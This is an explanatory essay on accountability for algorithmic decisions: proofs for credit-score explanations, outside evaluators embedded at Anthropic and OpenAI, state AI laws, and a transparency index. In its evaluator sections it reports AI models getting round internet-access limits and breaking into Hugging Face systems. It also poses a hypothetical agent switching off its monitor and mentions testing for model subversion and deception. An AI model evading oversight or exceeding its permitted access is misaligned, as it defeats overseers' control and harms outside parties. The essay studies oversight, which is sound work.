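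This would stop a lender from giving the loan applicant the invented weights of 3, −1 and −60, which also fit her 330 points. If the lender had committed to the real formula, applying LIME to the score would give the real weights, and the lender could not produce a valid proof for the invented ones.

She might still be unable to use the real weights, because they don't reveal the false entry in her file. As Freiesleben and colleagues showed, even a surprising weight may give her no ground for a challenge. A proof that the bank followed its settings also doesn't show that the settings are good. Unless a regulator chooses the settings, a bank could commit from the start to some that tend to hide the influence of a sensitive feature.

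LIME can also produce an empty explanation for someone far from the pass mark. If an applicant has 100 points and needs 350, the lender would refuse everyone similar to her. A version of LIME that uses only the lender's decisions would then find that no feature makes a difference. ExpProof can prove that this result is correct, but the applicant learns nothing from it about why she was refused.

Yadav and colleagues offer a variant, BorderLIME, that starts from the applicant's data and moves in several random directions until the decision changes. It then explains the decision at the nearest point where this happens. The explanation is somewhat informative, but it describes an invented person near the pass mark, who may have little in common with the applicant.

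A proof could have been more useful to CK, the Austrian phone customer. If the credit agency had committed to its formula beforehand, it could have proved that the formula produced her score without disclosing the formula or the other people's scores that the Vienna court's expert wanted for comparison. The phone operator would have had to confirm which score it received, because otherwise the agency could have proved only the favorable score it sent to CK and not the one it sent to the operator.

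## Outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies

A developer can prove which model it ran without showing that the model is safe or that anyone is monitoring what it does. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began letting outside evaluators work in their offices to investigate these questions. The evaluators study frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Other companies build products on these models, so someone harmed by a product may be several steps away from anything the evaluators see.

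### What each level of access can establish

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators have mostly tested models before release by sending queries and studying the answers. Suppose a developer uses an AI agent in its own research, and the agent switches off the program that monitors it. What an evaluator could learn about this depends on their level of access.

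| Access | Material | What an evaluator could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The finished model's answers | Whether the model will switch off a monitor in a test |
| Model internals | Earlier versions, internal calculations, unedited reasoning | When the behavior first appeared, and perhaps what triggers it |
| Documents, staff and systems | Logs, alerts, incident reports, interviews | Whether it happened in real use, and how the company responded |

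Tests on a finished model can come too late. In 2026 OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is itself an evaluator that wanted inside access, but its argument about timing is sound.

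METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out the first assessment inside an AI developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An evaluator who could only query Claude could not have tested that system.

Working in the developer's office doesn't guarantee good access, though. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

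### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. The table compares the arrangements that followed. It draws on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, and accounts of both.

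| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| What they may see | Nearly everything that Anthropic's own risk assessment team can use | Selected models, data, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Who chooses the questions | Amodei's pledge covers safety practices, incidents and training; METR writes its own risk assessments | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope |
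| Who pays | METR took no payment for the assessment it published in November, but used Anthropic's models free of charge | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays |
| Published by early December | An assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, and a review of its risk report | The terms of the pilots, but no final reports |

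The four assessors at OpenAI have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior.

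Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of a check on the company than an assessment written for outsiders would.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually specific about the pilot's limits. OpenAI approves which staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This is a serious gap, because some of the worst risks may arise inside a company long before it releases a model.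 A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, so the people overseeing OpenAI may learn about problems that the public can't.

Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. If an employee told Apollo that a manager had ignored an alert, that would be a useful lead, but Apollo might need the alert itself to report what the manager did.

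Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the program as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but suspects that OpenAI is retreating from that promise. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord discussed below. The broader assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend to start in early 2027 will be the fairest test, but they have not settled its details.

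In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI failed to follow its own safety policy, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

### What METR found, and what it had to leave out

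On 5 November, METR published the results of a longer assessment at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. Much of this work came before the October announcement. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

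METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own index of model capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and other reasonable analyses of those scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

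Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check how METR reached its overall judgment. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

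METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more important, because readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. Another evaluator who saw the same material might reach a different conclusion.

METR's other publication that day is better evidence for the value of inside access. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report stating that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. One indicator in it implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

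In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Nobody could have discovered this from the public report, whose statement was literally consistent with Anthropic's central estimate.

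An evaluator's review can also lead a company to correct what it tells the public. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version and promised another review if the changes affected METR's opinion.

### Whether the public can trust the evaluators

Anthropic justifies confidential access by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can read that information and publish their conclusions with whatever evidence they are free to share. CK's Austrian credit case led to a similar solution, in which a company shows its secrets to a court or authority instead of the customer. But the court or authority has legal power over the company, while METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

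Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. His evidence establishes such a conflict, but doesn't show that METR changed a finding because of it. METR's criticism of the August risk report suggests that it will contradict Anthropic in public.

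Some of the strongest evidence for the objection comes from METR, which in early 2026 assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto the public report, but each could withdraw before approving the use of its information, and METR would not reveal the withdrawal. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with the companies influenced how it designed the process and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

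Companies can also choose their evaluators. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its then latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A developer that can refuse one evaluator and invite another has some influence over what the public hears, even if it never edits a report.

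Money could make this worse. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, the consultancy that helped build Rotterdam's welfare fraud model. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no settled standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has more to lose than a nonprofit would from a finding that worries customers.

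Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that even perfectly independent evaluators would lack the standardized claims and agreed methods that let accountants verify a company's accounts. AI developers don't make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgments. On this view, publishing only an evaluator's verdict withholds the material that other researchers need to improve the methods.

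Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them in public reports. For example, Apollo will examine OpenAI's claim that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove the claim, but confirming it would require complete records, because incomplete records could omit an attempt.

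A third party could check the evaluators' work without publishing anything. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British office, refused on 4 December because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

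Anthropic's stated reason is a much weaker argument against this second request. A competitor could learn from a published report but not from a copy that the committee kept secret. Anthropic could still object that a parliamentary committee is more likely to leak than six people using company computers. It could address that concern by letting committee members, or an expert they choose, read the report in its offices.

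Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact only narrowly defined information and have evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board and, as the system matures, to a government body. A second evaluator could also help by reading the same evidence and reaching its own conclusion. OpenAI has four assessors but has mostly given them different questions, so they will do little to check one another's answers.

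### What laws and voluntary commitments add

Three American states have passed laws requiring large frontier developers to disclose information whether or not they invite evaluators. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The table shows who gets the main documents.

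| Document | Where it is required | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, describing how the developer handles catastrophic risks | All three states | The public |
| Report on each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part | California | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models | California | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
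| Report of a critical safety incident | California, within 15 days; New York, within 72 hours | A state office |

The public thus gets the developer's plans, and state officials learn when something has gone wrong. The developer writes all four documents. California also protects whistleblowers, which gives officials another source if a report leaves something out.

Illinois will go further from 2028. Its law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Each developer must hire its own auditor to check whether it complies with the law. An auditor could establish, for example, that a company ran the tests its framework promised. The audit doesn't assess whether the company's models are safe enough, so a company with an undemanding framework might pass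 easily.

How useful these audits are to outsiders will depend on how much of them they can read. New York City's hiring law shows that a duty to publish may achieve little when nobody can tell who is ignoring it. Uncertainty about who is covered should be a smaller problem here, because there are only a few frontier developers and the state can easily name them.

The federal government relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The companies will also form internal safety teams, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The December deadline doesn't require the companies to publish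 what the auditors find, so unless a company agrees to more, its auditor's report may not be shared with anyone else outside the company.

### How much developers publish about themselves

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what developers disclose publicly. For the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover how each company built its main model, what the model can do, and how the company distributes it and monitors its use. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

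The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Changes in the indicators and in the companies covered may explain some of the fall. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, but IBM scored 95, so at least some developers can evidently disclose in great detail. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the finished models and the effects of that use.

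Companies get credit on the index for disclosing a fact, even an unflattering one, so a developer that published a high rate of harmful answers could score better than one that published nothing. The index can't establish whether a disclosure is true, but an evaluator with access to the underlying records could help do so.

### What a harmed person can get from this

Suppose a chatbot tells a man to stop taking his heart medicine, and he ends up in the hospital. To hold the developer responsible, he would want the record of his conversation, the version of the model that answered, and any evidence that the company knew the model gave such advice. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI don't investigate individual complaints, and their published terms don't give him a right to their evidence.

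He might still benefit indirectly. Transluce is examining whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation, and it can publish results about released models. If it found that the tests missed a type of manipulation, someone harmed by it could cite the finding in court. Charnock and colleagues note that developers worry about this kind of legal risk, and that contracts with evaluators need rules for disclosures required by law. If OpenAI had redacted the finding, it would help him only if a court ordered its release.

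The state laws also target much larger harms. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could comply fully with its framework while its chatbot regularly gave individuals bad medical advice. The index's indicators on effects after release are closer to this problem, but they are among those on which companies disclose the least.

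Outside evaluators' work is even more remote from the refused loan applicant's case. If her lender had used Claude or ChatGPT to assess her application, the false missed payment would be in the lender's file, which METR and Transluce would not examine. She would need the lender to give her her data and review its decision. An evaluator's report could help her if the lender also had the model write the reasons for the refusal. Apollo's work on whether a model's reasoning would reveal subversion might show that the reasons such models give sometimes don't match what they did. She could then argue that the lender should not rely on the model's explanation of the refusal, but she would still have to get the missed payment removed.
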